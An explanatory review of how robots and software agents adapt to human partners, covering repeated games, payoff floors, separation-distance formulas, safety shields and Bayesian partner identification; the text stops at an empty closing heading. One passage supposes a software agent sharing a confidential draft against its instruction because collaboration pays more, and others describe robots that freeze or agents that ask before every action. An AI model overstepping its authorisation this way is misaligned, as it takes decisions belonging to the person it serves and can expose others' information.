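# Adapting safely to human partners: how an agent can move from a cautious default to close cooperation

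## What does it mean to adapt safely to a partner?

Safe adaptation is the problem of how an agent should change its behaviour as it learns about its partner, while keeping the harm from its own mistakes within limits. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a software assistant. The partner is the person or other agent whose behaviour affects the result. Game theory, robot control and statistics each study parts of the problem, mostly in separate literatures.

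An agent usually starts with a new partner from a safe default, behaviour its designers chose beforehand to limit harm under stated assumptions. The default has to suit careless partners as well as careful ones, so the agent achieves much less with a careful partner than it could. It can recover that loss by learning about its particular partner. But if it becomes less cautious because it has misjudged the partner, both may end up worse off than under the default.

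Robots that hand objects to people have run into both difficulties. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people a mobile robot assistant for about an hour while they assembled and painted a wooden birdhouse. The robot brought parts and took away what people had finished with. Classifiers decided when it should approach and when it should extend its arm. The team trained them on recordings of earlier sessions in which a hidden human operator drove the same robot, and on those recordings the timing classifiers were right about 98% of the time. But with live participants, an observer rated 37% of the handovers as bad. The most common fault during assembly and painting was that the robot mistook a movement that was part of the work for a request and interrupted the person. Six people said they felt rushed or found the robot impatient;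 three found it slow, or less efficient than working alone.

An earlier experiment tested each fault separately. In *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers*, Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu had 24 people unload dishes with a robot arm. In its proactive mode the arm fetched and presented the next dish at once, and in its reactive mode it waited until the person had finished with the last one. When participants also had to solve a sum for every dish, the proactive mode gave the best team performance but got the worst ratings. One participant described holding a plate, still working on the sum, and feeling obliged to take the next plate. The reactive mode was rated higher but got the least done, and one participant called it "almost too slow". A third mode slowed down or paused when the person had spent more than 1.36 seconds putting a dish away. It kept the better ratings and recovered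 some of the lost time. Without the sums, the three modes did not differ on any measure. How much a misreading matters therefore depends on what the partner is doing at the time, as well as on who the partner is.

The hidden operator in the birdhouse sessions seems to have handled this better than the classifiers did. At first, the operator handed things over in the middle of the desk for most people, and later varied the place from person to person. A model of the operator's choices predicted the place correctly in 92% of handovers from the first fifth of a session, and in 71% to 77% of those from the last three fifths. Tian and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of growing personalisation, but the evidence is indirect because the work also became less regular as people moved from gluing to painting.

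### The joining game

Game theorists model such situations as repeated games. In each round, the agent and the partner each choose an action, and the two actions together determine the agent's payoff. The history is the record of all actions so far. A strategy is a rule that turns any history into an action, or into probabilities for several actions. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, use this framework and assume that the agent knows all the payoffs, so it has to learn only the partner's strategy. The 1.36-second rule is a strategy in this sense, one that uses only very recent history. *NestRL* (2026) describes a trained agent whose strategy was to put off irreversible actions until its partner's behaviour revealed which recipe the partner was following.

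A small example will serve from here on. Each round the agent either works alone or joins its partner in a shared task, with these payoffs to the agent:

| | Partner does its part | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works alone | 3 | 3 |
| Agent joins | 5 | 0 |

If the partner does its part with probability *p*, joining gives an average payoff of 5*p*, which is more than 3 only when *p* is above 0.6. Unless stated otherwise, the agent sees after every round whether the partner did its part, even if the agent worked alone. This assumption is generous, because a robot can see whether a worker at the next bench finishes a job on time but not how the worker would have taken an object that the robot never held out.

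A *partner type* is one of several hypotheses about how the partner behaves. Suppose a reliable type does its part in 90% of rounds and an unreliable type does so in 40%. The *best response* to a partner's strategy is the strategy that does best against it. Against the reliable type, the best response is to join, which earns an average of 4.5 per round. Against the unreliable type, it is to work alone, which earns 3. An agent that keeps working alone when its partner is reliable therefore forgoes an average of 1.5 per round, and one that keeps joining an unreliable partner averages 2 instead of 3.

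Types are not always this easy to tell apart. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of language models on solving mazes by conversation, with about half the cells hidden from each model. In one exchange between two copies of the same model, the first gave positions as row then column, and the second as column then row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which read the same in either order, so the opening messages didn't show which order the partner was using. Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. How well an agent works alone is therefore poor evidence of how well it will do with a partner.

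Two further terms describe what an agent can count on before it has learned anything. The *maximin value* is the highest average payoff that the agent can guarantee itself whatever the partner does. In symbols it is

max over π₁ of min over π₂ of EV(π₁, π₂),

where π₁ is the agent's strategy, π₂ the partner's and EV the expected payoff. In the joining game, an agent that joins with probability *q* does worst against a partner that never does its part, and then averages 3(1 − *q*). That is largest at *q* = 0, so the maximin value is 3 and working alone secures it. *Exploitability* is how much a strategy can lose, compared with this guaranteed value, against the partner strategy that is worst for it. Here it is 3*q*: zero for an agent that always works alone, 1.5 for one that joins half the time, and 3 for one that always joins. The worst partner need not be hostile, since one who is merely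 absent does the same damage.

These ideas come from work on games such as poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the partner is an opponent. The minimax theorem, covered in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), implies that a good enough opponent in such a game can hold the agent to exactly its maximin value. An agent that settles for this value therefore gives up only the extra it could have won from a weaker opponent. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* still calls this too conservative against opponents of limited rationality, but adds that the obvious alternative, a best response to an estimated model of the opponent, is vulnerable to errors in the estimate.

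The maximin value is a much poorer guide with a partner who wants the same outcome. In the joining game, an agent that insists on its 3 will get 3 from a partner who would have made every round worth 5. Good will on both sides is not enough either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that shared goals often allow many solutions that are incompatible with each other. In its driving experiment, one language model had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Neither knew the other's type (here, its convention), and together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models (GPT-3.5) were already old, but a more capable driver with the wrong convention would still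 pull over to the wrong side.

### Safe for whom?

The word "safety" has at least three meanings in this field, and a guarantee of one kind says little about the others.

In game theory, adapting safely usually means guaranteeing the agent a payoff floor, a minimum it will earn whatever the partner does. If the agent earns less than the floor, the loss falls on its principal, Hammond and colleagues' term for the person or group an agent acts for. The partner's losses count only if the designer has included them in the payoffs. An agent in the joining game could therefore keep to its floor of 3 while letting down a partner who was counting on its help.

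In robotics, safety primarily means that nobody gets hurt, and the person at risk is the one within reach of the machine. *Compliant Blind Handover Control for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) considers an extreme case, in which a worker faces away from the robot and holds out a hand for a tool without looking. The robot has to bring the tool to the hand and judge when to let go, and the worker is in no position to correct it. A designer can rule out certain movements altogether, however high their payoff. If an injury were instead counted as a large negative payoff, enough successful handovers would outweigh it, and the worker never agreed to that trade-off.

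The third meaning is that the agent stays within what the person has authorised. Suppose someone tells a software agent to prepare a report alone, and the agent shares the draft with a colleague who reliably improves such reports. The agent earns 5 instead of 3, and nobody is injured. But it has made a decision that belonged to the person who gave the instruction. If the draft was confidential, that person bears the consequences, and others whose information was in it may too. Learning that the colleague is reliable 95% of the time gives the agent a good reason to ask for permission, but does not authorise it to share the draft.

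The autonomous robot in the birdhouse experiment kept interrupting its partners, which seems to have lowered their trust in it but not their sense of safety. Participants gave it and the human-operated robot almost the same score for perceived safety, 3.89 and 3.87, but their trust in the autonomous robot was clearly lower, at 3.54 against 4.10. Different people rated each robot, and a questionnaire score does not measure actual danger.

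### How fast, and how sure?

*Speed of adaptation* is the number of interactions an agent needs before it does nearly as well as if it had known its partner from the start. This number depends on the margin that counts as "nearly" and on whether payoff is measured in each round or averaged over all rounds so far. For example, an agent might work alone for ten rounds, correctly conclude that its partner is the reliable type, and join from then on. Measured by its payoff in each round, it has adapted after ten interactions. But it gave up a payoff of 1.5 in each of those rounds, 15 in all, so its average since the first round does not come within 0.1 of the best response until round 150.

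In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham use the stricter count, averaging payoffs from the first round. They require that after some number of rounds, with a chosen probability, the agent's average payoff is within a chosen margin of the best response's payoff if the partner belongs to a specified class, and within the same margin of the maximin value if it does not. For partners who ignore the history and draw their actions from fixed probabilities, they state that their algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to (*b*/ε)³ × 1/δ, where *b* is the range of the payoffs, ε the margin and δ the permitted chance of failure. They omit the proof because of its length. Under this formula, halving the margin multiplies the number of rounds by eight, and halving the permitted chance of failure doubles it.

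An agent that guarantees itself a minimum payoff tends to adapt more slowly. In experiments reported in *Best of Both Worlds* (2025), a learning algorithm without such a guarantee began winning against one weak opponent immediately. An algorithm that protected its maximin value, the highest payoff it can guarantee against any opponent, started winning later but then won at a comparable rate. Against a near-perfect opponent, the algorithm without the guarantee steadily lost money, while the one with it did not.

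A guarantee of a floor or a speed can have any of four strengths, and all four are possible in the joining game.

A guarantee may hold *in every case*. For example, an agent that works alone for 100 rounds earns exactly 300, regardless of its partner or luck.

A safety guarantee may hold *with high probability*. An agent that joins for 100 rounds with a partner who does its part 70% of the time, independently from round to round, has about a 99% chance of earning at least 300. That figure doesn't limit how bad the outcome can be in the remaining 1% of cases, and it applies to a single partnership. Across 200 such partnerships, about two would be expected to earn less than 300.

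The guarantee may hold only on average. Joining that same partner for a single round is worth 3.5 on average, comfortably above the floor, but yields nothing three times in ten. Many safety results in game theory are of this kind, although their wording can suggest a stronger guarantee. For instance, *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) requires every strategy that the agent uses, including its experiments, to stay above a floor against every possible opponent. The floor applies to expected value, so it holds against the worst opponent but does not limit the losses from a bad run of cards. That is often good enough for money over many hands, but it is a poor guarantee for a person standing next to a robot arm.

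Last, a guarantee may hold only *in the long run*. An agent that earned nothing in its first 1,000 rounds and the best possible payoff ever after would satisfy any condition on its limiting average, because a finite loss averages out to zero over infinitely many rounds. Powers and Shoham object to earlier criteria because those criteria set no requirement for any finite period. The long-run average is still useful for showing what cannot be done. Loftin and Oliehoek use it to show that in some games, no learning rule can provide even a long-run guarantee against every partner who is also adapting.

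## What is the safest way to start, and what does caution cost?

Designers mostly choose among four kinds of safe default, and each depends on a different assumption.

| Default | Safe as long as |
|---|---|
| Maximin strategy | the payoffs include every harm that matters, and the list of partner actions is complete |
| Plan that is safe whatever the person physically does | the person stays within assumed physical limits, and the machine senses and brakes as specified |
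| Stopping | a motionless agent harms nobody |
| Plan that counts on some minimal care | the person takes that care |

The maximin strategy depends on which actions and payoffs the designer includes in the game. In the joining game, working alone guarantees 3 because neither of the partner's two actions affects an agent that works alone. If the partner could also borrow the agent's tools, cutting the payoff from working alone to 1, then working alone would guarantee only 1. A designer who left out this third action would still calculate a guarantee of 3. The guarantee also doesn't protect a partner whose losses are left out of the payoffs, such as someone left holding a cabinet on the stairs when the agent switches to working alone.

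### How far away is far enough?

When a robot arm operates next to a worker, the harm to avoid is a collision, and physics limits what the worker can do. A designer can therefore work out the worker's *reachable set*, all the positions the worker could get to within a given time, and keep the moving robot out of it. Factories use a simple version called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must always be far enough away to stop before a person walking straight towards it could reach it.

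Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out the formula for this distance term by term. It adds up the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops, the distance the robot covers in that time, and some margins. The margins allow for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. For a robot that brakes at a constant rate, the distance is

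S = *v*ₕ(*T* + *v*ᵣ/*a*) + *v*ᵣ*T* + *v*ᵣ²/(2*a*) + *M*,

where *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *T* the robot's reaction time, *a* its braking rate and *M* the sum of the margins. With a person at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s, braking at 2.5 m/s² and margins of 0.2 m, the formula gives:

| | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to react and stop | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |
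| Person covers | 0.80 m | 0.32 m |
| Robot covers while reacting | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| Robot covers while braking | 0.20 m | 0.01 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Minimum distance | 1.30 m | 0.56 m |

Slowing the robot to a quarter of its speed cuts the required distance by 0.74 m. About two thirds of that reduction comes from the person having less time to approach, because the robot stops sooner. But the required distance never falls below 0.36 m, however slowly the robot moves, so under this rule a moving robot could not put a tool into anyone's hand. Close handovers need another mode, power and force limiting, which permits contact but caps its force.

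The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for robots that work alongside people. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, found that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has absorbed this specification. The formula is now in an annex that is mandatory for anyone who claims to follow the standard. ISO still lists the 2016 specification, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, as current but due for revision. The new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), is meant for factories. It excludes public places and does not cover the hazards of a robot driving around on a mobile base, as the birdhouse assistant did.

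*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical installation, in which a laser scanner monitors an inner and an outer zone around the robot. The robot runs at full speed while both zones are empty, slows steadily as someone crosses the outer zone, and stops when they enter the inner one.

How much work is lost this way depends on how often people come near. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a robot arm moving objects around a fixed circuit next to recorded human movements for 15,000 seconds (just over four hours). With a standard filter, which assumed a person approaching at a constant 1.6 m/s, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps. With the team's own controller, it completed 789. That controller used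 the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and the arm would come during an emergency stop, and it let the arm deviate from its path within limits.

That is 19 times as many, but the faster arm reached only 93% of the points on its route, while the slower one reached all of them. The two arms also did not operate at the same level of safety. In a test with a real arm and a live person, the new controller sometimes left the arm moving towards the person when the two were already closer together than permitted, because the person had approached too quickly for the arm to reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin, which would slow the arm somewhat.

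*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports a much smaller loss. Its stop zones grew and shrank with the robot's speed, and production took 11% longer than it would have without safety interventions. But Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that robots that can only avoid people may halt or withdraw so often that meaningful collaboration becomes impossible.

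Some of this caution protects nobody, because most monitoring systems can't distinguish a person from a driverless cart, so a passing cart slows the robot as much as a worker would. Himmelsbach and colleagues used thermal cameras to distinguish the two, and they propose a shorter separation distance for machines, since hitting one costs only money. Carts would then hold up production less, but a worker misclassified as a cart would have less protection.

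The formula also doesn't cover the worst case, because it assumes that people walk, at 1.6 m/s. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m in the half-second that the faster robot needs to stop, and so reaches it while it is still moving. Reaching can also be faster than walking. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the related standard ISO 13855 uses 1.6 m/s for a walking body but 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. At 2.0 m/s, the person's movement in the example would use up the entire margin.

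Designers sometimes assume that people will approach more slowly. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed a maximum of 0.8 m/s, given the size of the workspace. In the worked example, assuming this speed would cut the distance for the faster robot from 1.30 m to 0.90 m. If someone then approached at an ordinary 1.6 m/s, they would meet the robot while it was still moving at about 0.3 m/s.

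The hazard assessment, like the speeds, has to be right in advance. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, pointed out that the draft of ISO/TS 15066 called for experts to identify every hazard of a task before the robot went into use. They saw a conflict with robots that learn new tasks from the people they work with, because nobody has assessed the tasks a robot learns after it goes into use.

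### Why not just stop?

Separation monitoring works because the robot can always fall back on stopping. In Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety*, Clara Vu of Veo Robotics, a company that applies the method to standard industrial robots, says that "a stationary robot is assumed to be safe". That assumption is usually reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor, but it is harder to apply to a humanoid robot, which has to keep its balance while it stops. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that the stopping time depends on where the robot is in its stride and on how it balances, so designers can only measure many stops and plan for the slowest.

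Stopping a car can itself be dangerous. A car that halts in a motorway lane is safe only if every driver behind it notices in time. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, suggest that a self-driving car should pull over to the shoulder before it stops, and that it should not stop in the middle of an intersection. They tested the second rule in simulation. Their original controller sometimes stopped in the intersection, while a modified version drove through before braking. The modified version took slightly longer to reach its goal, and neither version had a collision. Pulling over safely also depends on other drivers if the car has to cross their lane to reach the shoulder.

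Caution can also stop a robot even when no accident is imminent. Suppose a delivery robot crossing a busy station hall avoids every place where a person might be. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 3.2 m after two seconds and within 6.4 m after four, so the area to avoid around each person grows from 32 to 129 square metres. With a dozen people nearby, these circles soon cover every route, and the robot stops and becomes an obstacle for everyone else. Trautman and Krause described this standstill in 2010 as the *freezing robot problem*.

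*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that even a robot that knows everyone's future path exactly can freeze if its planner doesn't model how people and robots make room for each other. In a dense crowd, the gaps are often too narrow to pass through until someone steps aside, so a planner that treats everyone else's path as fixed will never find a way through.

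One remedy is to assume that people will cooperate. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes a method called interactive Gaussian processes, which relies on the robot and the people around it working together to create paths that suit everyone. The method suits people who are already moving. A group standing in conversation may need to be asked to move, and other researchers have given robots speech and light touch for this purpose. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) instead have the robot predict where it would get stuck and steer around that area. They report over 80% less freezing than earlier methods in difficult scenes. But a robot in a full corridor has no way around the crowd and still depends on people making room.

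### Counting on a minimum of care

Traffic would hardly move if every driver planned for the worst that the others could do. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed *responsibility-sensitive safety*, which uses explicit assumptions about reasonable driving instead of the worst case. For example, a car must keep enough distance to stop safely if the car in front brakes as hard as a stated limit allows.

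Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s², and the designer assumes the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s². This example leaves out the full rule's allowance for the rear car speeding up during its reaction time. The rear car needs 50 m to stop and the front car 25 m, so a gap of 25 m is enough. If the front car actually brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m and the rear car hits it at about 7 m/s, even though the rear car followed the rule.

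Real drivers break these assumptions in many other ways, like cutting in or running red lights. Responsibility-sensitive safety requires a car to avoid a crash caused by someone else's mistake if it can do so without causing another, but it can't guarantee that the car will be able to. Inala and colleagues also point out that, in practice, the designer has to define acceptable behaviour for the car in every kind of situation. The original proposal did so formally for only a few, such as changing lanes.

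Their alternative is a *safety filter* that requires the designer to specify much less. A safety filter replaces a planned action when that action could lead to a state where harm is unavoidable. The designer chooses one backup action for the robot, such as braking gently in a straight line, and a set of backup actions for the person. In the main experiments, the person's set consisted of braking at least half as hard as the robot while steering up to 18 degrees either way.

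The ordinary controller proposes an action, and the filter, which Inala and colleagues call a shield, predicts the resulting state. The shield then calculates every position the robot and the human could reach from that state if both took their backup actions until they stopped. If any of these positions is a collision, the robot brakes. Otherwise, it carries out the proposed action. The shield somewhat overestimates this set of positions by design, so it may reject a safe action, but it will not approve one that could lead to a collision if both take their backup actions.

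At an intersection, this lets the robot go first when slight braking by the other driver would prevent a crash. A robot that allowed for the other driver accelerating would have to wait. Inala and colleagues prove that a shielded robot that starts from rest never collides with a person who puts avoiding a collision above everything else, always allows for the possibility that the robot will brake, and takes one of the backup actions whenever they can't otherwise be sure of staying safe. When there is no danger, the person may do anything.

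The team tested the shield on merging lanes, an intersection and a left turn across oncoming traffic. They put it on a controller that ignored people and drove straight for its goal. They compared this with a planner that tried to avoid people by assuming they would keep their current speed and direction. In 100 simulations with artificial drivers, the shielded controller had no collisions, unlike the planner, and was much faster.

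The result was different with 18 real people, who drove the other car with a keyboard. The shielded controller was still much faster, but the planner was somewhat safer. So the shielded controller must have had some unsafe runs, even though Inala and colleagues write in their introduction that the method avoids accidents with real as well as simulated people. They had made the shield's settings as aggressive as the artificial drivers allowed, and they expect more conservative settings to fix the problem, but they did not test this. Participants were told to race the robot but put safety first, and they risked nothing in a crash, so the results are weak evidence about accident rates on roads. They do show that a guarantee can fail when designers choose its assumptions to suit one group and then apply it to another.

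### Who bears the risk?

Each of these defaults is safe for people who behave as the designer assumed, but not necessarily for others. Those assumptions determine whom the default protects and who bears the downsides of that protection.

A shield that relies on other drivers to brake saves time for the self-driving car's passengers. The added risk falls partly on drivers who react slowly or whose tyres slip on ice, and they had no part in choosing the settings. Inala and colleagues state that their guarantee does not assign blame to the human driver, and that the designer is responsible for choosing assumptions that reasonable drivers would satisfy. But drivers who fail to satisfy those assumptions are still at risk.

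Assuming the worst of everyone creates other problems. Passengers arrive late, factories produce less, and pedestrians have to walk around a robot that has frozen in their way. People may also learn to push past a machine that always gives way. A software agent that asks its user before every action is similarly cautious. This takes up the user's time and is safe only if the user reads each request carefully.

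Even setting the human speed in the separation formula involves such a choice. If the formula assumes 1.6 m/s, the factory accepts slower production to protect people who walk, but anyone who runs towards the robot is still at risk. Assuming 0.8 m/s recovers some of that production but also puts people who walk at a normal pace at risk.

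## How quickly can an agent tell what kind of partner it has?

In the joining game, suppose the agent knows that its partner is either reliable, doing its part in 90% of rounds, or unreliable, doing its part in 40%. The agent can find out which by working alone and watching what the partner does. How many rounds this takes depends on how different the two types are, what the agent believed at the start, and luck.

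Bayes' rule gives the calculation. The agent keeps track of the *odds* of "reliable", the probability that its partner is reliable divided by the probability that it is unreliable. After each round, it multiplies the odds by how likely the result was with a reliable partner, divided by how likely it was with an unreliable one. A success multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. A failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.6, which is the same as dividing by 6, so one failure cancels slightly more than two successes. Starting from even odds, a run of successes has this effect:

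| Successes in a row | Odds of "reliable" | Belief in "reliable" | Chance of this run with an unreliable partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 69% | 40% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 11.4 | 92% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 25.6 | 96% | 2.6% |

Four successes in a row raise the agent's belief that its partner is reliable past 95%, but about one unreliable partner in 39 produces the same run. Many reliable partners take longer, since only 66% of them succeed four times in a row. On average, a reliable partner needs about six rounds to get there, and an agent that works alone in the meantime gives up a payoff of about 9. An agent that starts with only a 10% belief that its partner is reliable needs seven successes in a row instead of four.

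The 95% threshold is the designer's choice. Joining has a higher average payoff than working alone once the belief is above 40%, so an agent that trusted its even starting odds and considered only average payoff would join in the first round. Designers require more evidence partly because the starting odds are usually a guess and partly because the list of partner types may be wrong.

### When the partner fits none of the types

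Bayes' rule compares only the types on the agent's list. Suppose working alone pays 4 instead of 3, so joining is worthwhile only if the partner does its part more than 80% of the time, and the actual partner does so 72% of the time. After 72 successes in 100 rounds, the odds of "reliable" are about 3,700 to 1. The agent joins, expecting an average of 4.5, but gets 3.6, which is less than it would earn alone. Further rounds make it more confident that the partner is "reliable", so it keeps joining.

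The agent can also make the opposite error. In the original game, joining a partner who does its part 65% of the time is slightly better than working alone. But over many rounds the agent's belief settles on "unreliable" for any partner below about 69%, so it ends up working alone, even if it joins for a while after a lucky run.

The agent could catch the first mistake with a simple check. The chance that a truly reliable partner fails 28 or more times in 100 rounds is less than one in a million, so the agent could tell that neither type fits. Some robots build this check into their learning by including the hypothesis that their model of the person is wrong. As a robot's belief in this hypothesis rises, it predicts a wider range of movements and keeps further away from the person.

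Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated how quickly a robot could detect that its model of a person was wrong. Their simulated robot expected a person in a bookshop to walk to the door. The minimum time for the robot to go from 50% to 90% sure that this model was wrong ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where the person stood. It was longest in a cramped corner, where every route around the shelves might also have led to the door. At the assumed walking speed of 0.6 m/s, the person could cover 1.6 m in 2.7 seconds. These are the shortest possible times, so a real robot would probably take longer.

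### When working alone teaches nothing

So far, the agent has learned without taking any risk. Now suppose it sees the partner's effort only when it joins. Working alone still guarantees 3, but the agent learns nothing from it. If the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that its partner is reliable, it expects 2.75 from joining, so it works alone. After 1,000 rounds, its estimate is still 30%, and if the partner was reliable, it has earned 1,500 less than it would have by joining every round.

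A short trial can solve this. Suppose the agent joins its partner for four rounds and continues only if all four succeed. Over 100 rounds, the agent earns on average about 100 more than it would working alone if the partner is reliable, and about 6.5 less if it isn't. The trial is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a 6% chance that the partner is reliable, or at least a 26% chance if the partnership lasts only ten rounds. However, an unreliable partner fails in all four trial rounds 13% of the time, which leaves the agent 12 behind the safe default.

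In *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, Pandya and Liu (2022) studied a similar problem with a simulated robot and person moving around the same space. The person headed for a goal and steered away from the robot, more strongly the closer it was. A safety filter was meant to keep the robot a minimum distance from the person with at least 99.7% probability, provided the robot estimated its uncertainty correctly. They compared three ways of moving. One robot headed for its own goal, a cautious one stayed where it could already predict the person well, and an exploring one sought out situations where it was uncertain.

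When the robots had to learn only how the person moved when left alone, all three did equally well because they could watch from anywhere. Their results differed when they had to learn how the person reacted to them. The cautious robot moved away, and its predictions soon became accurate because the person no longer had any reason to react. But in new encounters, where the robot headed for its goal, the cautious robot's model predicted the person's behavior worst and the exploring robot's model predicted it best. Accurate recent predictions are therefore weak evidence that a robot knows how someone will behave when it comes closer.

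The safety filter intervened much more often for the exploring robot, an average of 19.7 times in 100 time steps, compared with 6.3 for the goal-directed robot and 0.9 for the cautious one. These interventions also kept the exploring robot away from the positions where it would have learned most, which made its model worse. This effect largely disappeared when the simulated person reacted strongly enough for the robot to see the reaction from outside the minimum distance.

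A person who doesn't react until the robot is very close is therefore the hardest to learn about safely. Pandya and Liu's experiments involved no real people, and in most of them the robot started with a model of the right mathematical form and only had to learn its parameters. Real people are likely to be harder to learn about.

### Calculating the time to learn

Designers want to know in advance how long a robot needs before it can rely on its belief about a person. Bajcsy and colleagues model how each observation of the person changes that belief under the robot's learning rule. This lets them calculate which beliefs the robot could reach within a given time, much as separation monitoring calculates which positions a person could reach. The worst-case time to learn is the longest that a person could keep the robot from becoming, say, 90% sure.

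In the joining game, the worst-case learning time is infinite, because an unreliable partner could succeed any number of times in a row. To get a finite answer, Bajcsy and colleagues exclude unlikely behaviour. In their driving example, another driver approaches an intersection and either goes straight or turns left. The calculation includes only steering movements that have a probability of at least 27% under the robot's model, given the driver's intention. If a driver does something less likely, learning may take longer than the calculated worst case.

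The robot car in this example wants to turn left across the other driver's path. It can plan for both manoeuvres all the way through, or plan for both only up to a set time and then commit to the likelier one. Starting from even odds, the simulations gave these averages:

| Plan | Distance still to go at the end | Smallest gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for both manoeuvres throughout | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
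| Commits after 0.33 s | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Commits after the calculated worst-case time | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |

A negative gap means a collision. The car that committed too early hit the other car and made less progress than the one that waited until the calculated time. When the starting belief favoured the wrong manoeuvre, the car that waited still kept an average gap of 0.54 m but finished 5.25 m from its goal. The smallest gap had a standard deviation of about 0.8 m across runs, so a positive average does not rule out collisions in some runs.

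Bajcsy and colleagues also ask which starting belief would guarantee that a robot learns any preference within a limited time. In the bookshop, their robot had to learn how much a person cared about reaching a goal and about avoiding obstacles. If it started out assuming that the person mainly wanted to avoid obstacles, it needed about 4.7 seconds to learn that they mainly wanted to reach the goal, because shelves blocked the direct route and both kinds of people would begin by walking around them. If it started with a weight of 0.25 on avoiding obstacles, on a scale from 0 to 1, it could learn any other preference in under 2.2 seconds.

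These figures aren't guarantees, because they assume that the person behaves in the most informative way possible. They can help a designer reject a bad starting belief, but setting a deadline for learning would require the worst-case calculation for every preference.

### Learning in advance from many partners

An agent can save time with a new partner by doing most of its learning beforehand. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained only with copies of themselves coordinated poorly with people in the cooking game Overcooked. Agents trained with an imitation of human players did better. Later researchers trained agents with large populations of varied simulated partners. The agent either learns one strategy that works reasonably well with all of them, or learns to recognise which kind of partner it has and respond accordingly.

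*Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, by Li, Ni and colleagues, reports another early experiment that used a library of strategies. In their game, Team Space Fortress, one player acts as bait to make a fortress lower its shield, and the other shoots at it. The researchers built 13 strategies for the bait and 11 for the shooter, and recorded how well each bait strategy worked with each shooter strategy. When a person joined, the agent calculated which strategy in the library gave the person's recent actions the highest probability, then played the strategy that had worked best with it. This amounts to Bayesian identification with equal starting odds, except that it uses only recent behaviour.

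The analysis covered 71 people. Those who played the shooter did 42.3% better with the adaptive agent than with one that switched strategies at random. The adaptive agent had no significant overall advantage over one that kept the same strategy. It was ahead in rounds 6 to 8, after five practice rounds, but people then learned to work with the fixed partner and caught up.

Adaptation made no significant difference for people who played the bait. The agent classified most of them as the same type and chose the same strategy 90% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that people may vary too little in this role, or that the library did not represent them well.

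A library can't contain every preference a person might have. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) combines a large model with a small one. In the simulation, a person picks up an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person corrects the robot if the place is wrong. The large model learned from 1,000 simulated preferences and supplied the small model's starting values. The small model then adjusted after each correction.

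Before adapting to the particular person, this method chose the right place 77% of the time with five objects and 41% with 25, compared with 67% and 29% for a simple model trained on the same data. Each update then took only 1,250 arithmetic operations for 25 objects, compared with about 400 million for updating the large model, and the two approaches were about equally accurate over 20 tasks with the same person. The simulated people corrected every mistake immediately, which real people often don't do.

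*Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2025) also uses small models, in a simulated household. Each model is a short decision tree that predicts whether a teammate will take a particular action, such as picking up a book. The first versions needed only 1,000 records of the teammates' actions. If the predictions keep failing, the agent revises the trees or switches to another model.

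### Learning what a partner can do

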